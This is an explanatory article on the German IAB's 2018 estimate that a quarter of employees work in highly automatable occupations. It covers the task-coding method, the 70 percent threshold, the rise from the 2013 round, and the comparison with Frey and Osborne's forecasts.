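# The German IAB's 2018 estimate that a quarter of employees work in highly automatable occupations

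## What the IAB measures and how it calculates it

About 15 percent of employees in Germany worked in occupations where computers or computer-controlled machines could have done more than 70 percent of the core tasks with the technology available in 2013. The share rose to about 25 percent with the technology available in 2016.

The 25 percent figure comes from *Substitution potential of occupations* (Dengler and Matthes 2018), an eleven-page brief in German. Katharina Dengler (who now publishes as Katharina Grienberger) and Britta Matthes wrote it at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The figure covers only employees subject to social insurance, which leaves out civil servants and most self-employed people.

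The IAB has made the estimate every three years, according to *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel* (Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche, 2026), a regional study for the institute. Both halves of the calculation go out of date because new machines and programs come onto the market and the work that makes up an occupation changes. So far there are rounds for 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each is labelled with the year of the technology it assumes and was published about two years later.

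The IAB measures an occupation's *Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*, or substitution potential, which is the share of its core tasks that available computers or computer-controlled machines could do fully automatically. This estimate reflects the present state of technology. In *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt*, their brief on the 2013 round, Dengler and Matthes argued that technology experts usually overestimate the effects of technological change, and that people should look at what is possible now before speculating about future automation. They were responding to forecasts, widely quoted at the time, that put about half of all jobs at risk.

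### The task lists

The IAB's calculation uses data from BERUFENET, a free online database in which the Federal Employment Agency describes the occupations known in Germany, mainly for careers advice and job placement. A matrix behind the public pages links each occupation to the skills and knowledge it requires. For the 2016 round, the matrix covered about 8,000 tasks in just under 4,000 occupations, according to Dengler (2019), *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, a statement to a commission of the German parliament.

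Dengler, Matthes and Paulus (2014), in *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt*, the methods report behind the first round, trace this matrix to a coding scheme from the 1980s that helped job centres match vacancies with applicants. The matrix was not designed for research, and they concede that it follows no uniform system. The agency does keep it current. By 2014 staff were checking about ten candidates for new entries every month, drawn from job advertisements, training courses and employers' requests.

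The calculation uses only core tasks, which the agency's occupational experts define as those without which nobody can practise the occupation. For occupations that require training, the experts base the core tasks on what the training covers. For other occupations, they use the tasks that have proved basic in filling such jobs. Knitting is a core task for a knitter but only a possible extra for someone who operates textile machinery. In 2014, cooks had 14 core tasks, including costing, making soups and checking deliveries, while baking, food hygiene and developing recipes were listed as extras. These lists describe an occupation as a careers adviser would, which may differ a good deal from what a particular cook does each day.

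### The coding

Three coders assess the tasks independently. According to Dengler, they research whether a computer-controlled machine or an algorithm exists that can do each task completely and automatically. Technologies that only help with a task do not count. Those still being tested are also excluded, so the IAB classed driving on public roads as not substitutable in both 2013 and 2016, although self-driving cars were being tested at the time.

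When the coders in the first round disagreed, they discussed the case and used the discussion to sharpen the coding rules. According to Dengler and colleagues, the coders learned that a verdict can become outdated. Driving an underground train had once been a clear example of work that a computer could not do, but it no longer was. In describing the coding, Dengler and colleagues give no voting rule for cases that discussion failed to settle and no figure for how often the three coders initially agreed. This makes it hard to judge from outside how much the individual verdicts depend on who made them.

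It is also hard to tell whether the coding rule changed between the 2013 and 2016 rounds. For 2013 the coders sorted tasks into five types from labour economics, two of them "routine" and three "non-routine". A task was routine if someone could break it down into steps for a computer to carry out, so Dengler and Matthes defined substitution potential as the share of tasks that machines could do "by programmable rules". The coders did much of the sorting by keyword. They coded anything with "management" in its name as non-routine, except managing the post, which computers could already handle. They coded operating machines as routine and the work of craft businesses such as bakeries as non-routine. They researched what computers could do only when they were in doubt.

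In Dengler's 2019 account, the phrase about programmable rules is gone and the coders research every task. However, she describes the two rounds as one procedure, and the brief on the 2013 round already mentions a task-by-task judgement of whether a computer could currently do the work. The underlying question probably stayed the same while the wording changed to cover machine learning, since a self-learning program does not follow rules written out for it. But a coder who looks up every task will probably find more usable products than one who looks up only the doubtful ones. If the search did become more thorough, some of the increase from 15 to 25 percent reflects that change, but the published descriptions do not show how much.

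### From tasks to percentages

Once the coders have finished, the arithmetic is simple. If occupation $i$ has $n_i$ core tasks, and machines could do $r_i$ of them, its substitution potential is

$$S_i = \frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

For example, Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2018), in *Immer mehr Tätigkeiten werden durch Digitalisierung ersetzbar*, list eight core tasks for a retail sales assistant in the 2016 round. Machines could handle five of the eight, or 63 percent (pricing goods, purchasing, accounts, taking payment, and receiving and checking deliveries), but not selling, displaying goods or advising customers.

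For a group of occupations $k$, such as all those in logistics, the IAB takes an average in which each occupation counts in proportion to its number of employees $N_i$:

$$S_k = \sum_{i \in k} g_i S_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{N_i}{N_k}$$

The headline figure is a different quantity. It is the share of all employees whose occupation scores above 70 percent:

$$H = \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i > 0.7} N_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

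The IAB scores each occupation by the share of its tasks that machines could do. It calls a score above 70 percent high, a score of 30 percent or less low, and anything between medium. The 25 percent is the share of employees who work in occupations with a high score. It does not mean that machines could do 25 percent of the work, or that a quarter of employees could hand over everything they do. *Digitalisierung in den Bundesländern*, a 2018 brief on the German states by Dengler, Matthes and Wydra-Somaggio, uses the same measure. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford also used a 70 percent mark in the best-known of the forecasts, but they applied it to the estimated probability that an entire occupation could be automated.

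One complication is that employment figures do not exist for the roughly 4,000 individual occupations, only for about 1,200 broader ones. The IAB therefore gives each broader occupation the plain average of the individual scores inside it. Kropp and colleagues illustrate this with typists, using scores from the 2022 round:

| Individual occupation | Core task | Could a machine do it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
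| Stenotypist | Office and administrative work | Yes | 100% |
| | Shorthand, over 120 syllables a minute | Yes | |
| Phonotypist | Office and administrative work | Yes | 50% |
| | Typing, up to 240 keystrokes a minute | No | |
| | Typing, over 240 keystrokes a minute | No | |
| | Typing from recorded dictation | Yes | |

The average of 100 and 50 is 75 percent. This is above the IAB's threshold of 70, so all 42,172 people who worked in the combined occupation in June 2024 fall into the high group, including the phonotypists, whose own score of 50 would be medium. The ratings are also a little odd, because they treat typing from a recording as automatable but typing itself as not. The combined occupation has little effect on the average for the wider group of 33 occupations. It accounts for about 1 percent of the group's 4.26 million employees and raises the group's score from 69.35 to 69.41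 percent.

Small changes in the scores can cause large changes in the headline figure because of the 70 percent threshold. In the 2013 round, about 4.4 million employees worked in occupations above the threshold, and another 2.5 million worked in occupations that scored between 60 and 70 percent. Many occupations have only a handful of core tasks, so reclassifying a single task can move an occupation over the threshold. If the coders decided that a machine could also advise customers, the score for sales assistants would rise from 63 to 75 percent, and everyone in that occupation would move into the high group.

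Besides the national figure, the IAB publishes average scores for 14 occupational segments, which group occupations by the similarity of their work, and for four requirement levels, which grade them by complexity. The levels follow the training that a job normally needs:

- Helper: no vocational training, or a one-year course.
- Skilled worker: at least two years of vocational training, or an equivalent qualification from a vocational school.
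- Specialist: a master craftsman's or technician's qualification, an advanced technical-school qualification or a bachelor's degree.
- Expert: a completed university course of at least four years.

The level belongs to the occupation and not to the person, so a graduate who works as a warehouse helper counts as a helper.

### Limits of the method

The formula for $S_i$ gives every core task a weight of one, which assumes that each takes up an equal part of the job, because BERUFENET does not record working times. A sales assistant who spends most of the day with customers is mostly doing work that machines could not do in 2016, yet the score is still 63 percent. Kropp and colleagues show how much the weights can matter with the Job-Futuromat, an IAB website where users can adjust the weight of each task. If an outside firm does the pricing and the accounts, and the boss does the buying, five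 tasks remain, machines could do two of them, and the score drops to 40 percent. The score could equally be too low for an assistant who sits at the till all day. Kropp and colleagues accept that BERUFENET is a classification by occupational experts rather than a measurement of workplaces, and defend using the scores for larger comparisons, such as which regions or groups of occupations should expect more change than others.

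The same task name can also cover quite different work. "Packing" means one thing for a skilled worker in a sweet factory and another for a docker, as Kropp and colleagues concede in their 2026 report. In the first round of coding, the coders worked from a list of tasks without looking at the matrix of occupations, so each task got one rating, which applied wherever the task appeared. Kropp and colleagues reply that individual ratings may be open to criticism but that the procedure is sound overall. This is reasonable if the mistakes are scattered and roughly cancel out, but less convincing for a task that many occupations share, because one wrong rating pushes all their scores in the same direction.

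The IAB could instead ask employees what they do. Dengler and colleagues acknowledge that surveys reflect new requirements sooner and show differences between jobs in the same occupation, whereas BERUFENET has only one description per occupation. But surveys often miss rare occupations, and respondents are fairly bad at judging whether a computer could replace their own work, which is what the IAB needs to know.

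By design, the IAB's coders mark a task as substitutable even if a person would do it more cheaply, more flexibly or better, or if legal or ethical obstacles hinder the use of a machine. Dengler answers the objection to this by saying that the scores concern only technical feasibility, and that people will probably keep doing the work where such obstacles exist.

In a footnote to their 2026 report, Kropp and colleagues say the IAB scores largely agree with other measures. They cite a 2023 comparison by Heß, Janssen and Leber with the values of Michael Webb, an economist who estimated the exposure of US occupations by matching the text of patents against job descriptions. They also found that recent changes in the IAB scores fit well with an index of exposure to generative AI by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization. The footnote gives no correlation for either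 comparison, and the second is weak evidence about the 2016 round because it concerns the latest changes in the scores. All three measures estimate what technology could do, so they might agree with one another and still be poor guides to what employers have automated.

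## The 2016 update: why the share rose from 15 to 25 percent

Between the 2013 and 2016 rounds, the number of employees in occupations with a high substitution potential rose by about 3.5 million. Dengler gives the full distribution:

| Substitution potential | 2013 round | 2016 round |
|---|---|---|
| High (above 70%) | 4.4 million (15%) | 7.9 million (25%) |
| Medium (above 30% and up to 70%) | 13.2 million (45%) | 14.6 million (46%) |
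| Low (30% or less) | 11.8 million (40%) | 9.0 million (28%) |

Employment growth accounts for little of the change. The total number of employees rose from 29.4 to 31.6 million, according to the IAB's *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe*, a chart comparing the rounds. If the high group had kept its 15 percent share of this larger workforce, it would have gained about 0.3 million people. The other 3.2 million it gained came from changes in occupations' scores. The medium group's share barely changed, although some occupations moved from it into the high group and others moved into it from the low group.

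### New machines, new task lists

Scores rose mainly because the coders marked tasks as automatable in 2016 that they had marked as not automatable in 2013. In their 2018 report, Kropp and colleagues found that the other possible causes mostly have the opposite effect. When the Federal Employment Agency's experts revise an occupation's list of core tasks, its score usually falls, and new occupations usually start with low scores. Shifts of employees between occupations had little effect.

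Dengler names four technologies that became ready for the market between 2013 and 2016. One is mobile collaborative robots. Unlike older industrial robots, they can move between places and work next to people, with sensors that prevent injuries. They can lift and position heavy workpieces. They are also the basis for service robots that pick goods in warehouses, load and unload machines, or bring meals and medical supplies to patients.

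Self-learning computer programs had a wider range of uses. With image recognition, they could check incoming goods and inspect assembled products. They could process insurance applications and tax returns without a clerk, plan lorry routes, work out how much fertiliser a field needs, and suggest candidates for a vacancy based on earlier hiring decisions.

3D printing had narrower uses. The coders now counted "making models" as automatable, which affected model builders and the technicians who make prostheses and dentures. Virtual reality, the fourth technology, lets engineers test a machine before it is built, shows inexperienced fitters the next step, and lets an architect's clients look around a flat before its renovation. Most of these uses only help people do the work, so virtual reality probably added little to the scores, although Dengler does not divide the increase among the four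 technologies.

The task lists changed too. In 2016 the agency's experts listed "making models" and "calculating" as core tasks less often than in 2013. Most of the tasks they added involved digital technology, for example using simulation software or geographic information systems, operating 3D printers, and following the legal rules for these tools. Others were in quality and process management, because new technology often brings new production methods.

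A few occupations were new. The agency adds an occupation to BERUFENET when its name has become common enough on the labour market and it has no predecessor. One example is the data scientist. People had analysed large amounts of data before, but the need for results in real time to control production or business processes was new. Another is the interface designer, who designs the screens and controls through which people use computers and other technical products. Machines could do none of this occupation's ten core tasks, so it entered the database with a score of zero.

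Dengler and Matthes conclude, under the subtitle "Few job profiles keep pace with digitisation", that occupations are changing more slowly than the possible uses of new technology. This is right as arithmetic, since an occupation's score would never rise if it shed each task as soon as a machine could do it. However, the job profiles are the agency's lists, which largely follow training courses. If a warehouse had automated its stock control in 2015, stock control would still have been a core task on the list in 2016. The scores therefore show that the lists lagged behind the technology, but are weaker evidence that the work itself did.

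### Which occupations changed most

In the 2013 round, helpers and skilled workers had about the same average score, around 45 percent. By 2016, the helpers' average had risen more than that of any other requirement level and was higher than the skilled workers'. The first two columns of figures below come from Dengler and the last two from Kropp and colleagues, who applied the 2013 scores to employment in June 2015 and the 2016 scores to employment in June 2017.

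| Requirement level | Average score, 2016 round | Change since 2013 round (points) | Share of employees in high group, 2016 round | Change since 2013 round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 58% | +12 | 47.6% | +27.0 |
| Skilled worker | 54% | +8 | 26.7% | +9.8 |
| Specialist | 40% | +7 | 15.4% | +2.4 |
| Expert | 24% | +6 | 1.3% | +1.2 |

Dengler infers that the technologies of these years mostly replaced simple tasks. The share of helpers in the high group more than doubled, partly because helper occupations tend to score either very high or very low, as Kropp and colleagues found in Saxony-Anhalt. When one big helper occupation enters the high group, a large share of all helpers moves with it. But Germany has far more skilled workers than helpers, so skilled workers still made up about 5 million of the 8 million in the high group.

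Men were more than twice as likely as women to work in a high-scoring occupation (33.8 versus 15.4 percent), mainly because more of them work in production. The share was also above average among employees under 25, at 31.1 percent. Kropp and colleagues attribute this to the number of young people who work as helpers or are training for a skilled job.

The differences between occupational segments were larger. Manufacturing occupations still had the highest average score in 2016, at 83 percent, followed by production engineering at 70, according to an appendix table from the IAB (2018). Social and cultural services had the lowest, at 13. The biggest changes, though, were in services:

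| Segment | Average score, 2016 round | Change since 2013 round (points) | Share in high group, 2013 round | Share in high group, 2016 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 56% | +20 | 2.7% | 47.6% |
| Business services | 60% | +19 | 14.2% | 32.2% |
| Cleaning | 39% | +17 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Health | 21% | −1 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| IT and natural science | 39% | slight fall | 22.7% | 22.1% |

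In transport and logistics, robots could by 2016 do nearly every task in moving materials and goods along a production line or supply chain. The main exception was driving lorries, buses and cars, because the technology was still being tested, though the coders did count driving trains as automatable. The segment's average of 56 percent therefore combines warehouse jobs that had become highly automatable with road-driving jobs whose main task was not yet counted as automatable.

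The rise in business services came mostly from software that encoded laws and regulations, some of it self-learning. By 2016 the coders rated every core task of skilled workers in tax advice as automatable. In cleaning, collaborative robots could now clean pipes and industrial plant.

Scores for health occupations fell slightly because increases in some occupations nearly offset decreases in others. 3D printing raised the scores of some occupations in medical technology, while the score for nurses dropped from 25 percent to zero. In 2013 BERUFENET listed eight core tasks for nurses, and machines could do two of them: hygiene in hospitals and surgeries, and hospital information systems. By 2016 the experts had removed both, together with pharmacology and ward duty, and had added general medical care and assistance. None of the five remaining core tasks was automatable.

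Dengler attributes the drop to administrative work becoming a smaller part of nursing. This may be true of the information systems, but hygiene is not administrative work, and nurses presumably still followed hygiene practices and used the hospital's computers. At least some of the drop seems to reflect a change in what the experts listed as essential rather than in what nurses did.

The explanation for IT and natural science is more convincing. Automatable tasks became less important there, and many new tasks appeared that machines could not do. In the natural sciences, employees spent less time operating particular instruments and more time analysing data.

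The share of employees in high-scoring occupations varied from place to place mainly because of differences in industry. In 2016 it ranged from 14.6 percent in Berlin to 30.0 percent in Saarland, as Dengler and colleagues calculated in their brief on the German states, and among districts it reached 51.8 percent in Dingolfing-Landau in Bavaria. The share was 53.7 percent in manufacturing but only 3.3 percent in hospitality, and manufacturing accounted for 25.6 percent of employees in Saarland but 7.7 percent in Berlin. Saarland's manufacturing employees were also more likely to work in high-scoring occupations, at 63.9 percent against 44.7 percent in Berlin. Every state's share had risen since the 2013 round, but the ranking of the states had hardly changed.

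### How much the 70 percent threshold matters

The skilled warehouse logistics worker (*Fachkraft Lagerlogistik*) is one occupation that moved from the medium to the high group. BERUFENET listed the same 11 core tasks for it in 2013 and 2016. In the 2013 round, coders counted five of these as tasks machines could do, or 45 percent. In the 2016 round they counted eight, or 73 percent, adding checking incoming goods, loading and unloading, and stock control. This put the occupation in the high group, so everyone employed in it counts towards the headline figure. If the coders had counted only seven tasks, the score would have been 64 percent and the occupation would have stayed in the medium group.

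The broader occupation that includes these workers, skilled workers in warehousing, scored 72.0 percent, and warehouse helpers scored 83.5 percent. Both occupations employ a lot of people, and both had scored below 70 percent in the 2013 round. In Saxony-Anhalt, they made up 4.2 percent of all employees in 2017 and so account for roughly two fifths of the 9.8-point rise in the high group's share. In the state's Börde district, one employee in ten worked in them, and the high group's share rose by 16 points, the most of any district in the state.

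The result is similar in Hamburg, which has a very different economy. Buch (2019), in *Entwicklung der Substituierbarkeitspotenziale auf dem Hamburger Arbeitsmarkt*, counted 25,200 warehouse helpers and 10,200 skilled warehouse workers among the city's 168,000 employees in high-scoring occupations. Together, these two groups account for nearly 4 percentage points of the city's share, which had risen by 8.5 points.

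For Germany as a whole, the calculation is possible only for the entire transport and logistics segment, which employed just under 10 percent of employees. The share of the segment's employees in high-scoring occupations rose from 2.7 to 47.6 percent, which accounted for over 4 of the 10 points by which the national figure rose. Finance and insurance added more than another point. The share in that industry rose from 1.6 percent in the 2013 round to 47.6 percent in the 2016 round, when skilled bank clerks had a score of 76.5. Together, the segment and the industry employed about an eighth of the workforce and accounted for more than half of the national increase.

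Scores could also rise sharply without raising the overall share of employees in the high group. The average for cleaning rose by 17 points, almost as much as in transport and logistics, but it started so low that hardly any cleaners entered the high group. Scores in trade also rose strongly, mainly because machines could now check incoming goods, but the share of trade employees in the high group was 3.5 percent in both rounds. Many were just below the threshold, including retail sales assistants at 63 percent. Buch gives 67 percent for the related occupation of *Verkäufer* (shop assistant), where machines could do four of the six core tasks.

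This might suggest that the jump from 15 to 25 percent is an accident of where the IAB drew the line. It is not. Kropp and colleagues report how many employees fall into each ten-point band of scores, which makes it possible to try other thresholds:

| Threshold | Share above it, 2013 round | Share above it, 2016 round | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.6% | 51.1% | 11.5 |
| 60% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
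| 70% | 14.9% | 25.0% | 10.1 |
| 80% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 10.8 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 3.8 |

The share of employees in the high group rises by at least 10 points at each of the four thresholds from 50 to 80 percent, and the IAB's own threshold of 70 percent gives the smallest rise. The growth was in occupations with scores above 80 percent. The share of employees with scores between 80 and 90 percent tripled from 3.4 to 10.4 percent, while the share between 70 and 80 percent fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.3 percent. In the 2013 round, only 8.6 percent of employees were in the band just below the IAB's threshold, so even if all of them had crossed it, they could not account for the whole increase. Some occupations must have moved up from lower scores, as warehouse logistics did.

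The threshold makes the change look proportionally larger. If everyone is placed at the midpoint of their ten-point band, the average score rose by a little over a fifth, from about 40 percent in the 2013 round to 49 percent in the 2016 round. The share of employees in high-scoring occupations rose by two thirds. The band just below the threshold had also grown by 2016, to 13.8 percent of employees, or about 4.4 million people. Their occupations could enter the high group if the coders reclassified one or two tasks.

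## The English journal article: 15 percent, not half of all jobs

*The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market* (Dengler and Matthes, 2018) estimates that 15 percent of employees in Germany are at risk of automation. It appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in December 2018, ten months after the brief that reported 25 percent. Its figure is lower because it uses the 2013 round, which Dengler and Matthes first published in German in 2015.

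The article was a reply to studies that put about half of all jobs at risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. The best known of these had come out in the same journal the year before.

### The case for half of all jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of automation. Osborne and Frey (2018) explain in *Automation and the future of work* that machine-learning experts first judged 70 occupations. The experts read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and assessed whether state-of-the-art computer equipment could do them, assuming the algorithms had enough data to learn from. The descriptions came from O\*NET, a US database similar to BERUFENET.

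Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on the 70 verdicts. The model linked the verdicts to features of each occupation, such as how often people negotiate, look after customers or develop new ideas. From these features, it estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of the US workforce. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was at least 70 percent.

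Other researchers applied the US probabilities to the mix of occupations in the EU and put 54 percent of employees at high risk, according to Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*. Dengler (2016) noted in *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment* that researchers who matched the US occupational codes to German ones often found similarly high values for Germany.

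Osborne and Frey give several reasons for taking the 47 percent seriously. One is that agriculture employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent, so someone estimating the scope for automation in 1900 would probably have arrived at a similar figure. Another is that their model was better at predicting experts' verdicts that had been hidden from it than the simpler model in a later OECD study, which put only 14 percent of jobs at high risk. This shows that the model reproduces the experts' judgement well, but not that the experts were right.

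They also answer the objection that people in the same occupation do different work. They argue that a taxi driver or a cashier does much the same job everywhere, and that where the work varies, employers can simplify it to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all of them in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* gives warehouses as a more recent example of a workplace that engineers can redesign to allow automation.

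### From occupations to tasks

Dengler and Matthes assume that machines replace tasks, not entire occupations. They found that almost every occupation includes some tasks that machines cannot do. Classifying a whole occupation as either automatable or not means ignoring those tasks. Research on earlier computerisation supports this assumption. According to Arntz and colleagues, routine work declined mainly because people in nearly all occupations did less of it, and only to a small extent because routine jobs disappeared.

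Dengler and Matthes then score German tasks directly. Matching US codes to German ones assumes that occupations with similar names involve similar work in both countries. This is open to doubt. Matthes, Dauth and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*, point out that German employers select applicants largely by occupational qualifications, and that training and later jobs are closely linked. BERUFENET describes occupations as they exist in this system, so Dengler and Matthes could assess their tasks without using the US assessments. As in the IAB's briefs, they consider only existing technology and make no forecast.

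Dengler and Matthes calculated the result both ways to show how much the first assumption matters. If entire occupations are replaceable, about 47 percent of German employees worked in a substitutable occupation in 2013. If only certain tasks are replaceable, the share falls to 15 percent. Both calculations cover the same country and year, so the difference of 32 percentage points comes from how each treats occupations that machines can only partly do.

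The difference is so large because many employees worked in occupations with scores in the middle of the range. About 40 percent were in occupations that scored above 50 percent in the 2013 round. If an occupation counted as wholly replaceable once machines could do a little under half its tasks, the result would be close to 47 percent. The exact match with the US figure is presumably a coincidence, since the data and methods differ.

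Arntz and colleagues found a similar contrast using Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They linked these to a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that 9 percent of US employees had a highly automatable job. The share for Germany was 12 percent. When they used the same model but assumed that everyone did the typical tasks of their occupation, the US share rose to 38 percent.

| Employees in the high-risk group | Occupation treated as uniform or wholly replaceable | Differences in tasks taken into account |
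|---|---|---|
| United States, survey of workers | 38% | 9% |
| Germany, BERUFENET tasks for 2013 | 47% | 15% |

The US comparison is the more direct test of Frey and Osborne's result because it starts from their probabilities. Frey and Osborne object to the 9 percent because the model behind it also used workers' sex, education and income. On that approach, they write, a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This objection does not apply to the IAB's 15 percent, because the coders looked only at tasks.

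However, the methods of scoring tasks and scoring occupations overlap. Frey and Osborne's experts also looked at lists of tasks, and the IAB also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Kropp and Dengler concede in *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany* (2019) that the IAB's measure may overstate the share of automatable jobs, because people in the same occupation do different work and jobs can adapt.

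Arntz and colleagues are less worried about this. Because the 15 percent is similar to the results of job-level studies, they infer that BERUFENET's 4,000 occupations capture the relevant differences well enough. But only the 2013 round gives a similar result. The 2016 round gives 25 percent, twice their own estimate for Germany. They also cite a survey in which 13 percent of German employees thought new technology was likely to replace them within ten years. This figure is close to 15 percent too, but the employees were predicting what would happen to their own jobs, whereas the IAB's coders were assessing what machines could already do.

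### Substitution potential and employment growth

Dengler and Matthes also examined whether employment grew more slowly where scores were higher. Besides the task data, they used the IAB's Establishment History Panel, which covers German workplaces and presumably supplied the employment figures.

They found a negative association. As Matthes and colleagues report it, employment grew by about 0.75 percentage points less for every 10 points of additional substitution potential. If $\Delta S$ is the difference between two scores and $\Delta g$ the difference in employment growth, both in percentage points, then

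$$\Delta g \approx -0.075 \, \Delta S$$

The association is statistically significant after controlling for employees' age, sex, qualifications, nationality, working hours and type of contract (fixed-term or permanent), as well as industry, workplace size, region type, and whether the workplace is in eastern or western Germany.

The formula implies that employment in an occupation with a score of 80 percent grows 4.5 points less than in an otherwise similar one with a score of 20 percent. Matthes and colleagues do not give the period this growth covers, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. Total employment rose by about 7 percent between the 2013 and 2016 rounds, so if the estimate covers about three years, a typical high-scoring occupation could still have grown, but more slowly. If it covers a single year, the effect would be very large.

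Matthes and colleagues also compare employment growth across occupational segments from 2013 to 2016, without the controls. Employment in manufacturing occupations and business services grew less than average, while some of the segments with the lowest scores grew most. But employment also grew strongly in production engineering and in transport and logistics, despite their fairly high scores.

Dengler and Matthes conclude that employment grows more slowly as substitution potential increases. This gives the scores some outside support, since scores unrelated to real workplaces would be unlikely to correlate with employment growth after so many controls. It does not show that automation caused the slower growth, because foreign competition or a change in what customers buy could also hold back an occupation, and controlling for industry removes only part of such effects. *Beliefs about Bots*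 (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, cites Dengler and Matthes for the lower average growth but notes that some highly automatable occupations have still grown, with demand, regulation and skill shortages as possible reasons.

The association is also no stronger for occupations above 70 percent. An increase from 20 to 30 percent goes with the same reduction in growth as an increase from 70 to 80 percent, so the association gives no reason to treat the 15 percent as at risk and everyone else as safe.

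### Did the earlier studies overestimate the risk?

Dengler and Matthes argue that earlier studies overestimated the probability of automation because they did not start with tasks. The comparison of 47 and 15 percent supports part of this argument by showing that treating occupations as wholly replaceable can triple the result. The treatment of partly automatable occupations still mattered in the 2016 round, when about twice as many employees worked in occupations scoring above 50 percent as in those scoring above 70 percent.

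The 15 percent figure itself is much weaker evidence against a forecast. It concerns the technology of 2013, while a forecast for the following 10 to 20 years would have to be judged by the technology of 2023 to 2033. Someone could consistently believe that 15 percent of employees were in highly automatable occupations in 2013 and that half would be by 2033.

How far this defence helps Frey and Osborne depends on what their figure means, and their descriptions of it vary. Dengler and Matthes read studies of this kind as covering the next 10 to 20 years. Osborne and Frey say that their estimate "wasn't even a prediction" and concerned what technology could do over an unspecified number of years. Yet Frey told the New Statesman that the estimate was the "most methodologically solid prediction out there". They asked their experts about state-of-the-art equipment, which is fairly close to the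 IAB's question. The IAB's much lower figure is a serious challenge to the 47 percent if both describe the technology of their time, but both can be right if the 47 percent describes a later state of technology.

The IAB's own results had also changed by the time the article appeared. The share had risen by ten points in the 2016 round, and according to the IAB it reached 34 percent in the 2019 round. Over six years of technological change, it had risen more than half of the way from 15 to 47 percent. An estimate that changes this quickly cannot show that a forecast for a much later date is too high.

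The IAB's estimate does not prove Frey and Osborne right, because their 70 percent mark applies to the probability of automation and the IAB's to the share of tasks that machines could do. If the IAB's estimate rose to 47 percent, nearly half of employees would work in occupations where machines could do most of the tasks, but many of those occupations would still include work that only people could do.

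The article's use of "at risk" for the 15 percent is a more basic problem, because another 45 percent of employees in the 2013 round worked in occupations with a medium score, and their jobs were not necessarily safer. Osborne and Frey make a similar point about the OECD's study, in which only 14 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 70 percent, but the median job had a probability of 48 percent.

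Their example of agriculture is also hard to answer by counting tasks. Farms still need people for some tasks, but far fewer people than in 1900. If machines take over half of an occupation's tasks, employers might keep all their workers and give them other work, or keep only half of them to do the remaining tasks. The scores do not distinguish between these outcomes.

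## Does a high score mean that jobs will disappear?

The press treated the 25 percent figure as a warning about jobs. On 15 February 2018, the website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, ran the headline "Robots and computers could replace every fourth worker". Lenz (2018), in *Digitalisierung und Beschäftigung*, quotes it as an example of alarming coverage. "Could" is faithful to the brief, but "every fourth worker" is not, because machines could rarely do the whole job. About three quarters of employees in the high group worked in occupations that scored 90 percent or less.

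Dengler and Matthes interpret the figure as a measure of technical feasibility and a sign of who will need training. Dengler told the parliamentary commission that the increase did not mean an equal loss of jobs, and that occupations would change much more often than vanish, which made education and further training one of the biggest challenges. Matthes and colleagues warned the same commission against reading the scores as a forecast of job losses. They recommended fewer and broader training occupations because people with a narrow specialisation find it harder to move into other work.

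The scores only partly support this argument, because they show which tasks machines might take over but not what people should learn instead. Matthes and colleagues seem to accept this limit, since they also call for new ways to describe the skills that occupations, industries and regions need.

### The objection from the German Economic Institute

The employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW) was worried about people choosing a career. In *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft von Berufen*, Burstedde and Schirner (2019) complain that the Job-Futuromat predicts a bleak future for occupations in which firms urgently need staff. Many of these firms need the staff to manage their digital change.

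Their main example appears in iwd's *Mensch oder Maschine?* (2019), an article from the IW's news service. Mechatronics technicians, who build and maintain machines that combine mechanics, electronics and software, scored 100 percent for 2016. Yet their number grew by almost a third between 2013 and 2018, and in 2018 only 19 of them were unemployed for every 100 registered vacancies. They set up, connect and program the robots in modern factories, and step in when the robots cannot handle something.

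Similarly, machines could do six of the eight main tasks of electronics technicians for automation, but not the work on the automation technology itself, so more automation means more demand for these technicians. The article also mentions electronics technicians for industrial engineering, whose occupation scored 70 percent. People who enter it despite its score could expect to earn about 4,000 euros a month without a degree.

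These examples show that a high score is a bad reason to avoid an occupation. The coders may still have been right, since employers may be short of staff for work that a machine could do, but only at a higher price. All the growing occupations in the article are technical ones with a shortage of workers, so we cannot infer from them how high-scoring occupations did in general.

The IW's stronger argument, made in iwd, is that many of a mechatronics technician's tasks may be automatable one by one, but it takes a person to combine them into something useful. The IAB's formula doesn't account for this, so an occupation can score 100 percent even if no machine can do all its tasks in the right order in a real factory.

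In response to the wider criticism, the IAB says that the scores were never predictions. The IW objects that new technology rarely replaces whole occupations, but the IAB's method assumes this too. Still, a school-leaver could easily take the Job-Futuromat's results for a forecast. It opens with the question of whether a robot could do the visitor's job, and its result for cashiers was that robots could already do 100 percent of their tasks.

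### Employment in high-scoring occupations

As a first check, Dengler and Matthes compared each occupation's score in the 2013 round with its employment growth between 2013 and 2016 in the 2018 brief. According to Lenz, they found only a weak correlation and cautioned that the scores provide little information about actual effects on employment.

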